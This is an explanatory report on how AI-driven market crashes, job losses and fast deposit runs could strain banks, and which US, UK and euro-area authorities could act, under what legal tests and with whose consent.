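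The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a report by staff of the two US market regulators, an investment company used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500. The program based its selling speed on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell faster. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent for the day.

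The futures exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny a share. Economists still disagree about how much blame the large seller deserves. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, arguing that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

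The flash crash shows that simple programs can bring down prices without any bad news, and that even a very short pause in trading can help. But the traders did not share a model, so the crash is poor evidence of what a monoculture would do. It also ended quickly because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell. If AI companies' profits collapsed, buyers would not return at the old prices after a pause.

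It is unclear how many trades generative AI now makes without a person's approval. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), ECB researchers found that banks and asset managers were increasingly using AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. They also found that it could help asset managers with research. None of these uses requires an AI model to trade on its own. The researchers called for better data on AI use, so supervisors may not notice if autonomous trading becomes common. Danielsson says the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking. Their decisions to sell assets or cut off another bank could matter more in a crisis than an investment fund's trades.

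A trading crash could frighten depositors even if prices soon recovered. If trading programs pushed a healthy bank's shares down by 40 percent in ten minutes, some large depositors might move their money before they learned why.

Exchanges and the market regulator are best placed to respond because they can stop trading. Under US rules, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 normally halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. These circuit breakers stopped the market four times in March 2020. They do not stop depositors from withdrawing money, so the prudential regulator would need to use the pause to find out whether the bank itself was in trouble. A halt can also make the fall worse if traders rush to sell before it begins.

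### Job losses and unpaid loans

AI could also weaken banks by succeeding. If it did the work of many people and companies very quickly, some of them would be unable to repay their debts. Kerbl's paper includes this among four scenarios for AI and the banks:

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI | AI keeps improving at about the pace of mid-2025 | Criminals use deepfakes to manipulate markets |
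| Fast and powerful AI | AI agents take over a broad range of mental work | Laid-off workers and failing firms default on loans |
| Artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | AI matches or far exceeds human experts at all economically important mental work | Control of AI and conflict between states matter more than bank losses |
| AI winter | AI disappoints, or works well but earns too little | AI company values collapse and households become poorer |

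Kerbl thought in 2025 that the world was already in the first scenario. For the first two scenarios, he recommended that banks hold enough capital to absorb losses, and cash in case of a sudden shock. He also warned that overly strict rules on AI could leave companies less able to adapt. In the third scenario, he argued, controlling AI would be outside the main job of financial authorities.

He also points out that the AI winter could coincide with either of the more powerful scenarios. If rivals could easily copy a very capable model, competition would drive down its price. Its developer might never recover its costs, while other companies used the cheap copies to replace staff. Banks could then face losses on data centres and mortgages at the same time.

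Job losses would hurt banks more slowly than a run. People who lose their jobs can often keep paying their mortgages for a while from savings, redundancy pay or unemployment benefits. Suppose 5 percent of the borrowers at a bank with $100 billion of equal-sized loans eventually stop paying, and the bank recovers 60 cents on the dollar. It loses $2 billion, the same as on the data centre in the earlier example. But it may have a year or more of profits to help cover the loss. If 20 percent stopped paying, the bank would lose $8 billion, which would use up all its capital.

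Past defaults may be a poor guide to who will default next. AI is likely to affect office workers with good salaries and large mortgages, whom lenders have usually considered safe. Banks may therefore hold too little capital against their mortgages. If local employers also closed or cut staff, house prices in the area could fall, and banks would recover less from each default.

American households were in fairly good shape to withstand this in late 2026. According to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report, household debt was below its historical median relative to the size of the economy, and most homeowners had a lot of home equity. But late payments on car loans were well above their historical median.

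The evidence that AI is already causing such losses is mixed. In a speech on 29 September 2026, Barr said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, but that governments and businesses should prepare (Campbell 2026, *Barr*). The ECB noted in November that weaker demand for workers could strain vulnerable households, although energy costs and slow growth could also explain some of that weakness. About 20 percent of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, but a company that adopts AI may produce more with the same staff. National totals, however, can hide losses in particular jobs or towns.

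A slow economic crash could still cause a sudden bank run. Depositors might first learn of a bank's losses on mortgages and business loans from its quarterly results. If those losses were large, uninsured depositors could withdraw their money within a day, as Silicon Valley Bank's did after it announced losses on the evening of 8 March 2023.

The treasury and the legislature are best placed to respond to mass job losses, because they can support incomes before people default on their debts. But they would be short of money because, as Kerbl notes, governments would collect less tax while paying more in unemployment benefits.

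### How authorities would respond to a slow crash

In a bank run, the authorities have hours to replace the cash that depositors are withdrawing. They have more time in a slow crash, but emergency loans to banks do not restore borrowers' lost income or the lost value of assets.

A central bank can cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for households and companies and reduces payments on some existing loans. Lower rates also raise the price of the fixed-rate bonds that banks already hold, the kind of asset that weakened Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve reported in November 2026 that US banks still had large unrecorded losses on fixed-rate assets.

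Rate cuts work slowly, however, and cannot make an unwanted data centre useful. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 5.25 percent in September 2007 to almost zero by December 2008, but the United States still had a deep recession. At the end of 2026, higher energy prices had pushed up inflation, and the ECB noted that major central banks were raising rates or otherwise tightening policy. Some US policymakers had floated an increase of half a percentage point in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). A crash would reduce spending and probably inflation, but a central bank might hesitate to cut rates until it saw this happening.

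If investors all try to sell bonds and nobody will buy, the central bank can buy them itself. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to buy at least $700 billion of government and mortgage bonds, and eight days later it promised to buy as much as needed. These purchases help when a sound bond has no buyers because everyone wants cash. They are harder to justify for the debt of a developer with an empty data centre, because the central bank would be taking over a loss that the developer's lenders had chosen to risk.

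Prudential regulators can let banks use some of the capital they built up in better years. The bank that lost $2 billion on a data centre had to shrink by $23 billion to restore its capital to 8 percent of assets. If the regulator lowered the requirement to 7 percent, the bank would have to shrink by only about $12 billion. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut one such requirement for UK banks from 1 percent to zero. Lowering requirements works only if banks have built up the capital beforehand, and it leaves them with less protection against the next loss. Frightened depositors may also prefer a bank that keeps its capital high.

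Governments can cut taxes, pay higher unemployment benefits or put public money into banks, but they usually need the legislature's approval. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to deal with the banks' bad assets. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October, about two weeks after the request. That was quick for such a large law, but much slower than the run on Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers tried to withdraw most of its deposits in two days.

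Governments may also have less money to spend this time. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that long-term interest rates on government debt had reached their highest levels in two decades, and the ECB warned that higher energy prices and weak growth could leave governments less able to respond to a shock. A government that borrowed heavily to fight an AI crash could push its bond prices down further, adding to the losses of banks that held those bonds.

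Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare its response before the crash. He proposes limits on circular investment and opaque debt, prosecution of fraud, and more generous unemployment insurance. The government would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud that rents out computing power. It would also fund AI research that companies had stopped paying for. A new agency would regulate digital companies, some of them like utilities. He also wants to separate companies that develop AI models from those that own data centres. He calls this a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 US law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

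Most of these measures would shape the industry after a crash but do little to stop one already under way. Higher unemployment benefits are the main exception, because they would quickly help people keep up their loan payments. Limits on circular investment and opaque debt could reduce the danger if Congress passed them beforehand, though a sudden ban could cut off companies that already depended on that funding and make the crash come sooner.

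Ramzanali also opposes bailing out AI companies, other technology companies or the financial firms that lose money on them. He argues that any help should give the public something in return, such as shares in the company. Ruling out bailouts would discourage reckless lending if investors believed it, but a government would find it hard to let a large bank fail. It could protect depositors and let shareholders lose their money, as US authorities did in March 2023. The public cloud he proposes could itself become a partial bailout. If the government paid $8 billion for a data centre worth $6 billion, the extra $2 billion would go to the owners and their lenders.

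## Which US authorities can act, and whose consent do they need?

US agencies can use only the emergency powers Congress has given them, and none of the main ones depends on what caused the crisis. The legal tests concern whether a bank can pay its depositors, or whether its failure would seriously damage the economy, so officials would have the same options in a run that began with a deepfake or cyberattack as in any other.

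Several bodies have to agree before anyone can use the strongest powers. The table runs roughly from the fewest consents to the most.

| Power | Who uses it | Legal test | Votes or consent | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans to banks | Regional Federal Reserve Banks | The bank offers acceptable collateral | None outside the Federal Reserve | Time limits on loans to banks short of capital |
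| Closing a bank | The agency that chartered it, with the FDIC as a backstop | The bank is insolvent, cannot pay depositors, or meets another legal ground | Usually none | Each agency can close only its own banks |
| Paying insured depositors | FDIC | The bank has failed | FDIC alone | Normally $250,000 per depositor; the FDIC must use the cheapest method |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Treasury Secretary | The use fits US commitments on stable exchange rates | President | No guarantees for money market funds |
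| Emergency lending under section 13(3) | Federal Reserve Board | Unusual and exigent circumstances; borrowers cannot get enough credit elsewhere | Usually five governors, plus the Treasury Secretary | Open to a broad group of borrowers; no insolvent firms |
| Bank holiday | President and Treasury Secretary | The President proclaims an emergency | Both | Covers only members of the Federal Reserve System |
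| Systemic risk exception | FDIC | The cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability | Two-thirds of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards, then the Treasury Secretary, who consults the President | The bank must already have failed; other banks repay the loss |
| Orderly liquidation | FDIC | A financial firm's failure would seriously harm financial stability, and no private rescue is available | Usually the same as for the systemic risk exception, plus a court if the firm objects | Does not cover insured banks or non-financial companies |
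| Guarantees for many banks at once | FDIC | Markets for assets or credit have seized up | Two-thirds of both boards, the Treasury Secretary, the President and Congress | Solvent banks and their parent companies only |

Six of these nine measures need the Treasury Secretary's agreement. Without it, the Federal Reserve can still make ordinary loans, and the other agencies can still close banks and pay insured depositors.

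### Lending to a bank that is still open

The Federal Reserve needs nobody's permission to lend through the discount window. A bank can borrow at once against collateral it has already pledged. Silicon Valley Bank's problem was that it had pledged too little. If a bank's capital has fallen below the legal minimum, the Federal Reserve can normally lend to it for no more than 60 days in any 120, but this limit would rarely matter in a two-day run.

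Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows emergency loans on wider terms, including to firms that are not banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, the Fed used this power in the 2007–09 crisis to give tailored help to four firms it considered too big to fail: AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America.

Congress ended that practice in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve (2015) told Congress in a letter that it could now extend emergency credit only through broad programmes, and could not use them to save a failing firm from bankruptcy. At least five firms must be eligible for each programme. The U.S. Code also bars programmes designed to take assets off a single company's books, and requires the Treasury Secretary's approval before any programme begins. The Bank Term Funding Program of March 2023 met these conditions because it was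 open to banks nationwide.

At least five of the Federal Reserve's seven governors must normally vote for a loan that is not secured by US government or agency securities. The Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* (2024) describes an exception that lets as few as two governors approve a loan when fewer than five are available. The exception could save time if a run began overnight.

If an attack disabled one large bank, the Federal Reserve could not create an emergency programme for that bank alone. It could still make the bank an ordinary loan if its staff could check the collateral and the payment system could deliver the money.

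### Who closes a bank?

A bank's charter is its licence to operate, and the agency that granted it normally decides when to close the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters national banks such as JPMorgan Chase Bank. State regulators charter the rest, which is why California closed Silicon Valley Bank and New York closed Signature. The FDIC then takes over as receiver. It can also appoint itself receiver of a failing state bank if the state does not act.

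Credit unions, which are owned by their customers, have a separate system. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) charters the federal ones, insures deposits up to the same $250,000 limit, and can take over a failing institution itself.

Charters affect how quickly the authorities can act. If six banks chartered by six different states ran out of cash on the same morning, six state regulators would each have to decide whether to close one. If all six were national banks, the Comptroller could make all the decisions. Either way, the FDIC would need staff for six receiverships at once.

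The *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* allows the authorities to close a solvent bank if it is likely to be unable to meet its depositors' demands in the normal course of business. A sound bank could meet that test if a cyberattack had shut down its computers for several days. The chartering agency would then have to choose between closing the bank and giving its engineers more time to restore them.

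When a bank fails, the U.S. Code requires the FDIC to protect insured deposits in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Suppose a failed bank has $10 billion of insured deposits, $10 billion of uninsured deposits, and assets that will sell for $17 billion, or 85 cents for every dollar deposited. If the FDIC pays only the insured depositors, it pays out $10 billion, gets back $8.5 billion and loses $1.5 billion. If it pays everyone, it loses $3 billion. It therefore has to let the uninsured depositors bear their share of the loss, unless a buyer will take on all the deposits at no greater cost to the fund.

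### Protecting uninsured deposits

The systemic risk exception lifts this restriction. The FDIC's board has five seats, including those of the Comptroller and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. When both boards are full, the exception needs four votes at the FDIC and five at the Federal Reserve. Two opponents at the FDIC or three at the Federal Reserve could block it, even if the Treasury Secretary and the President wanted to go ahead.

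After the votes, the Secretary must find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would reduce that harm. The Secretary must notify two congressional committees within three days, but does not need their approval.

Officials can begin preparing to use the systemic risk exception before a bank closes. A 2023 FDIC memorandum recommending the exception listed First Republic along with Signature, although First Republic did not fail until 1 May. But the FDIC can use the exception only for a bank already in receivership, so it cannot stop a run on an open bank by promising to cover all its deposits.

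Officials had more freedom in 2008 because Congress did not restrict the exception to failed banks until 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses of the exception. Five were during the crisis of 2008–09, and none of those five involved a bank in receivership. One was a partial guarantee of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets, and another was a programme that insured business payment accounts without limit at both healthy and weak banks.

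The 2023 guarantee is the only case in which the FDIC used the exception after a bank had closed. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature together had an estimated $231.1 billion of uninsured deposits. The FDIC expected protecting those deposits to cost $16.7 billion, about 7% of their value, and charged the cost to 110 other banks.

The Congressional Research Service gives arguments for and against the guarantee. The guarantee may have prevented runs that would have brought down more banks. But the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation, and other banks might have coped without help. Officials with broad powers may also use them too readily, and large depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to check whether their bank is sound. This last concern would grow if people let AI agents choose their banks. If the government seemed likely to cover every deposit, an agent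 might pick the bank with the highest interest rate.

In 2026, Congress changed the reporting rules for the exception but not the votes needed to use it. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on 11 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Selected Versions of H.R. 6644* (2026). Under the Act, whenever the FDIC uses the exception, the bank's regulator and congressional auditors must report on why the bank failed and what its supervisors did wrong, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026).

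The same law lets well-run banks hold more reciprocal deposits before stricter rules apply. These are large deposits that banks divide among themselves so that each part falls under the insurance limit. This change may do more to prevent runs than the new reports, because it leaves companies with less uninsured money.

A second bill could change the powers themselves. The House passed the Main Street Capital Access Act by 270 to 155 on 21 July and sent it to the Senate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026). The White House supported it in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). The bill would make the Federal Reserve review the discount window's technology and opening hours. It would also let the FDIC choose a costlier way of handling a failed bank to avoid making the largest banks even larger.

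### Guaranteeing deposits at banks that have not failed

If AI agents were moving money out of hundreds of open banks, officials might want to guarantee deposits at all of them. The law allows something close to this, but only if Congress approves.

Under the U.S. Code's *Liquidity event determination*, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must first agree, each by a two-thirds vote, that a "liquidity event" is under way. The Treasury Secretary must consent in writing and, after consulting the President, set a maximum amount for the FDIC's guarantees. The President can then ask Congress to approve the plan by joint resolution, and the FDIC cannot issue any guarantees until Congress does.

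The Senate has a fast timetable for such requests. If the President sent one on a Monday while senators were away, the Senate would have to reconvene by Wednesday. From Friday, a senator could move to take up the resolution, and debate could last at most ten hours. The House would also have to pass the resolution. Members could agree to move faster, but otherwise the Senate's timetable alone would take longer than the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

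The legal test may also not fit a bank run. It requires a liquidity event, in which firms across the markets cannot sell assets without an unusual discount, borrow against them on normal terms, or get unsecured credit. If depositors were moving money from small banks to large ones while bond markets worked normally, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this counted. Only solvent banks and their parent companies are eligible, so someone would also have to decide which banks were solvent.

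Congress can approve guarantees ahead of time, as it did in March 2020, when it authorised the FDIC to run a guarantee programme until the end of that year. It also changed the law so that such programmes can cover payment accounts that earn no interest, which many companies use to pay wages.

The Treasury can use the Exchange Stabilization Fund without a new vote in Congress. The fund was created in 1934 to steady the value of the dollar, but the law also lets the Secretary use it to deal in credit and securities with the President's approval. In September 2008 the Treasury used it to guarantee money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which many savers treat like bank accounts. Within weeks, Congress prohibited the Treasury from doing this again, and the ban remains in the U.S. Code. Brookings (2018) lists the loss of this power among several limits that Congress imposed after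 the crisis.

The ban did not stop the Treasury from setting aside up to $25 billion from the fund in March 2023 to absorb any losses on the Bank Term Funding Program. The law does not mention or prohibit guarantees of bank deposits, so a Secretary who tried to use the fund to guarantee them might face a legal challenge while depositors were deciding whether to trust the guarantee.

The President could also halt business at banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks on 6 March 1933, and three days later Congress passed a law that still lets a President proclaim an emergency in which member banks may do only the business that the Treasury Secretary permits. All national banks are members, but many state banks are not. A bank holiday would stop the agents' withdrawals at member banks, but it could also stop wage and card payments and push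 customers of the remaining banks to withdraw while they still could.

### When the failing firm is not a bank

An AI-triggered crash might first ruin a hedge fund, a securities broker or a bank's parent company. Such firms normally go through bankruptcy, but the Dodd-Frank Act created an alternative called orderly liquidation. The FDIC takes over the firm, borrows from the Treasury if necessary, and winds it down, with shareholders and creditors bearing the losses.

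For a liquidation, the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving on each of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards. For a broker, or a group whose largest US subsidiary is a broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) votes in place of the FDIC's board. For an insurer, the director of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office must agree, and the liquidation takes place under state law.

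The Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and make seven findings, including that bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and that no private rescue is available. If the company's directors object, the Secretary must ask a federal court in Washington for permission. The court has 24 hours to decide whether the government's main findings are reasonable. If it does not rule in that time, the takeover goes ahead.

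AI developers fall outside this system because a company generally has to earn at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities to qualify, and selling AI models or renting out data centres does not count. If a large AI company failed, it would go into ordinary bankruptcy even if hundreds of banks depended on its software. A bankruptcy court could let the company keep operating, but its main job would be dealing with the company's creditors. Financial regulators could ask for service to the banks to continue, but they would not be in charge of the bankruptcy.

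Market regulators are also needed when trading is part of the problem. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. It can also issue temporary emergency rules and, if the President does not object, close a whole stock exchange for up to 90 days. In September 2008 it banned investors from betting against the shares of about 800 financial companies. If trading programs drove down a sound bank's shares, the SEC could suspend trading in them. Depositors would then not see a falling price that might frighten them, although the suspension could frighten them too.

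The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and many other derivatives. In an emergency, it can order a futures exchange to restrict trading or change how much cash traders must put up. Both the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to act in a repeat of the 2010 flash crash, because selling of futures quickly affected share prices.

### The bodies that bring the agencies together

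The Financial Stability Oversight Council makes sure the agencies involved are working from the same facts about threats to the whole financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, SEC, CFTC and NCUA.

The Council can place a large financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, even if the company is not a bank, by a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary. But it cannot lend, close a bank, halt trading or order its members to do so. The 85 percent test applies here too, so the Council cannot use this power on an AI developer.

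Most of the Council's AI work in 2026 consisted of meetings. Between March and May, it and the Treasury held four roundtables with banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators. The second, on 7 April, was about value and efficiency, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Bessent and Powell met with bank chiefs about Mythos the same day.

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) reports that participants asked for clearer and more consistent regulation, but it announces no new rules. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council, argued that outdated rules can threaten financial stability by making banks reluctant to innovate. Her argument is more convincing for cyber defence than for AI agents that move deposits.

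At its July meeting, the Council heard from its AI working group and discussed AI's effects on jobs and markets, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). It was still working on new guidance about which non-bank companies to designate. At the 29 September meeting, Treasury staff described the financial system as resilient, and members approved a $9.3 million budget for the next fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

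Some members of Congress want the Council to do more. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, and her colleague Brittany Pettersen called for immediate action on AI threats to Americans' accounts and to financial stability (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congresswoman Brittany Pettersen Urge Immediate FSOC Action*, 2026).

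A separate body, the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), coordinates work on cyberattacks. The Treasury leads this group of federal and state financial regulators, which works with a council of private financial firms. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks that Anthropic-class AI now poses a systemic cyber risk* (2026) reports that the committee and council's shared priorities in 2025 included assessing AI risks, making cloud services more resilient and rehearsing responses to attacks. During an attack, FBIIC could help regulators share information about a failed supplier, but only a bank's own regulator could order the bank to act.

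### What regulators can require of cloud and AI suppliers

Banks remain responsible for work they outsource, so regulators usually deal with suppliers through the banks. Regulators can tell a bank to negotiate a better contract, test a backup or stop using an unsafe service.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets a bank's federal regulator directly examine and regulate certain services that a supplier performs for the bank, as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. These services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and similar functions. The bank has to report the arrangement within 30 days.

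The Act probably covers a cloud company that stores a bank's account records, and arguably an AI company whose model scores the bank's loan applications. But the authority extends only to the work done for banks. An examiner could review how a cloud company protected its banking customers' data, but could not use the Act to decide how the company built data centres for other customers or when an AI developer released its next model.

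A rule the banking agencies adopted in 2021 gives banks 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident. Suppliers must alert affected banks as soon as possible if a disruption is likely to last at least four hours. Regulators therefore learn of incidents sooner than they would through an annual examination, but 36 hours is long compared with the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

The gap is bigger for credit unions, because the NCUA's power to examine their technology suppliers expired at the end of 2001. The NCUA can ask a credit union about a supplier, but it cannot require the supplier to accept an inspection. An attacker might find a weak point in a small software company that serves hundreds of credit unions.

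US law also has no general procedure for naming a cloud or AI company a critical third party, meaning a supplier that so many financial firms depend on that its failure could threaten the financial system. Each regulator sees such a supplier mainly through the firms it oversees. The OCC might know how many national banks use a model, and the SEC might know how many brokers use it, without either agency knowing the total.

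Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Council's third roundtable that regulators were rewriting their guidance on suppliers because it had been vague for too long (Federal Reserve Board, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, 1 May 2026). In April, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC had also revised their guidance on the risks of financial models so that it no longer applied to generative or agentic AI. Bowman expected banks to manage those systems through their other risk controls.

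This did not make unsafe uses of AI legal, because banks' duty to operate safely comes from law, while guidance describes what examiners expect. Bowman argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose, and rules for conventional statistical models may be unsuitable for an agent that can send payments. But banks and examiners lost a specific standard before they had a replacement. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

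### Could a financial regulator restrict an AI model?

A banking regulator could stop a bank from using a particular model if it found the use unsafe. It normally has to give the bank a hearing first, but if the danger is serious, such as a threat of insolvency, it can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The bank then has ten days to challenge the order in court. The SEC and CFTC can also act against brokers, exchanges and other firms they oversee when automated systems break market rules.

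None of these agencies has clear legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The export controls on Mythos and Fable came from the Commerce Department, and the model review that Bessent helped design was voluntary.

This matters most for AI agents that belong to depositors. If a popular assistant told millions of customers to leave a sound bank, the bank's regulator could not rely on the Bank Service Company Act, because the assistant would be working for the customers. The regulator could press banks to block the assistant's logins or limit its payments. That would slow withdrawals, but customers might see it as evidence that the bank was in trouble. For a quicker correction, officials would have to ask the AI company to change the assistant's behaviour, and the company could refuse.

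## Which authorities would act in the UK, the EU and across borders?

The United Kingdom gives most emergency powers to the Bank of England, while the United States spreads them across several agencies. The euro area divides them between European bodies and the authorities of its 21 member countries.

| Task | UK | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising banks | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England | ECB for the largest banks, national supervisors for the rest |
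| Emergency lending | Bank of England | National central banks, unless the ECB's Governing Council objects |
| Taking over a failing bank | Bank of England | Single Resolution Board for the largest and cross-border banks, national authorities for the rest |
| Protecting deposits | Financial Services Compensation Scheme, up to £120,000 | National schemes, up to €100,000 |
| Overseeing markets | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Mostly national market regulators |
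| Committing public money | Treasury | Each country's finance ministry |

### Who acts in the UK?

The Bank of England lends to banks against collateral on terms it publishes in advance, and needs nobody's permission to do so. If a bank needs help on other terms, the Treasury has to approve the loan, because taxpayers could bear the loss.

The PRA decides when a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Bank of England then decides how to handle the failure. It can sell the bank, move its business to a bridge bank, or make shareholders and creditors absorb the losses so that the bank can stay open. It must consult the Treasury and the FCA, and needs the Treasury's consent if the plan could cost public money. A small bank whose failure would do little wider harm normally goes into a special insolvency procedure, which requires a court order. The compensation scheme then aims to pay insured depositors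 within seven days and recovers the cost from the industry.

The FCA, as the market regulator, can suspend trading in a bank's shares and pursue people who spread false information to move the price.

The UK Treasury can guarantee deposits at an open bank much faster than US officials can. On the evening of Thursday 13 September 2007, news broke that the mortgage lender Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next morning customers queued outside its branches. On Monday evening the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed their deposits without waiting for Parliament to pass a law, and the queues soon disappeared. The run had started because depositors heard about the central bank's help, so an emergency loan may frighten depositors if they hear of it before officials explain it.

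Having the lender, the supervisor and the resolution authority in one institution saves time when a bank could fail within hours. But an institution that missed a bank's problems may be slow to admit that the bank is failing, and may be tempted to lend to it instead.

### How the Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank UK

Silicon Valley Bank's British business had been a separate company since August 2022, with its own capital and under PRA supervision. Customers withdrew heavily on Friday 10 March 2023 as the American parent failed. That evening the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the British company into insolvency, because the company had a limited presence in the UK and performed no functions critical to the financial system. In the meantime the company would stop making payments and accepting deposits.

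In an insolvency, each eligible customer would have received up to £85,000, the limit at the time, and waited for liquidators to recover the rest. A start-up with £2 million in its account would have had about 4 percent of its money to pay staff. Technology companies spent the weekend warning the government that many of them would run out of cash.

Early on Monday 13 March, the Bank of England sold the company to HSBC for £1. The company had about £5.5 billion of loans and £6.7 billion of deposits, according to HSBC. Depositors kept all their money and taxpayers paid nothing, but holders of the company's riskiest debt lost their investment. The Treasury also had to change the law by order, because UK rules separate large banks' retail business from their riskier activities. Without an exemption, HSBC's retail bank could not have bought and funded the company as it planned.

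The rescue took about two and a half days, and three things made it possible. Nobody could withdraw money over the weekend, so HSBC knew what it was buying. HSBC was large enough to take the risk after a hurried examination. And the business was a subsidiary, so British officials could sell it without the FDIC. The US guarantee did not cover depositors at Silicon Valley Bank's branch in the Cayman Islands, which was legally part of the American bank.

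If no buyer had come forward by Sunday night, the insolvency would probably have gone ahead. The Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025 has since given the Bank of England another option. The Bank can now use money from the compensation scheme to give a small failing bank new capital, and the industry repays the scheme later.

### Who acts in the euro area?

The ECB directly supervises about 110 of the largest banks. It also sets the terms on which all banks can borrow from the central banking system against good collateral. If a solvent bank runs out of this collateral, its national central bank can make an emergency loan at its own risk. The ECB's Governing Council can object by a two-thirds majority if the loan would interfere with monetary policy.

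Under an agreement the ECB published in 2020, a national central bank must notify the ECB before making emergency loans of more than €500 million to one bank, and the ECB's Governing Council considers the risks once the total exceeds €2 billion. Withdrawals at the rate Silicon Valley Bank's customers requested them would pass €2 billion in under half an hour.

The ECB normally declares when a large bank is failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board in Brussels then decides whether a private rescue is possible and whether taking over the bank would serve the public interest. The European Commission has 24 hours to approve or object to the Board's plan, and in some cases the member states' ministers also have a say. National authorities carry out the plan. If the Board finds no public interest in a takeover, the bank goes through its own country's insolvency procedure.

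This can work quickly. In June 2017 depositors drained the Spanish bank Banco Popular of cash. The ECB declared it failing on the evening of 6 June, and by the next morning the Board had sold it to Santander for €1. Its branches opened as usual. But most of Popular's business was in one country, and the bank had already been looking for a buyer.

Depositors rely on national guarantee schemes, which have seven working days to pay them. The European Commission proposed a common scheme in 2015, but governments have been unwilling to share the cost. A guarantee may therefore be less convincing in a country whose banks and government are both in trouble. In March 2013, the first rescue plan for Cyprus would have taken 6.75 percent even of insured deposits. Parliament rejected the plan and depositors below the insurance limit kept their money, but the banks stayed closed for almost two weeks.

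### Where would a fast run strain the system?

Suppose a bank based in one euro-area country has subsidiaries in two others, and depositors' AI agents begin moving money out on a Saturday. Since October 2025, euro-area banks that offer ordinary euro transfers have also had to let customers send instant ones at any hour. Officials would therefore not have the weekend pause that US authorities used in March 2023.

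The home country's central bank would need to value the collateral for an emergency loan and ask the ECB whether the bank was solvent. Authorities in the other two countries would want the local subsidiaries to keep their cash, because their deposit schemes would have to pay depositors if the subsidiaries failed. Meanwhile, the Board would be looking for a buyer and preparing a plan for the Commission. Each of these steps is reasonable, but several depend on the others, and the bank would keep losing deposits in the meantime.

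The Board can stop the outflow by suspending payments, but only until the end of the next business day, so a suspension helps most when officials have a plan almost ready. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, depositors fled Sberbank Europe, an Austrian subsidiary of Russia's largest bank. The Board suspended most payments and let depositors withdraw only a daily allowance. By the evening of 1 March, it had arranged sales of the bank's Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries, while Sberbank Europe itself went into insolvency proceedings.

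A bank could still be short of cash after a takeover. The Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay for, holds about €80 billion. If a bank with €500 billion of deposits lost a quarter of them, it would need €125 billion. That is more than the Fund holds, so the bank would still depend on central bank loans.

### Which technology suppliers do regulators oversee?

The UK and the EU, unlike the US, have a formal procedure for naming a technology company a critical third party. The EU's procedure comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets choose the companies. They start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

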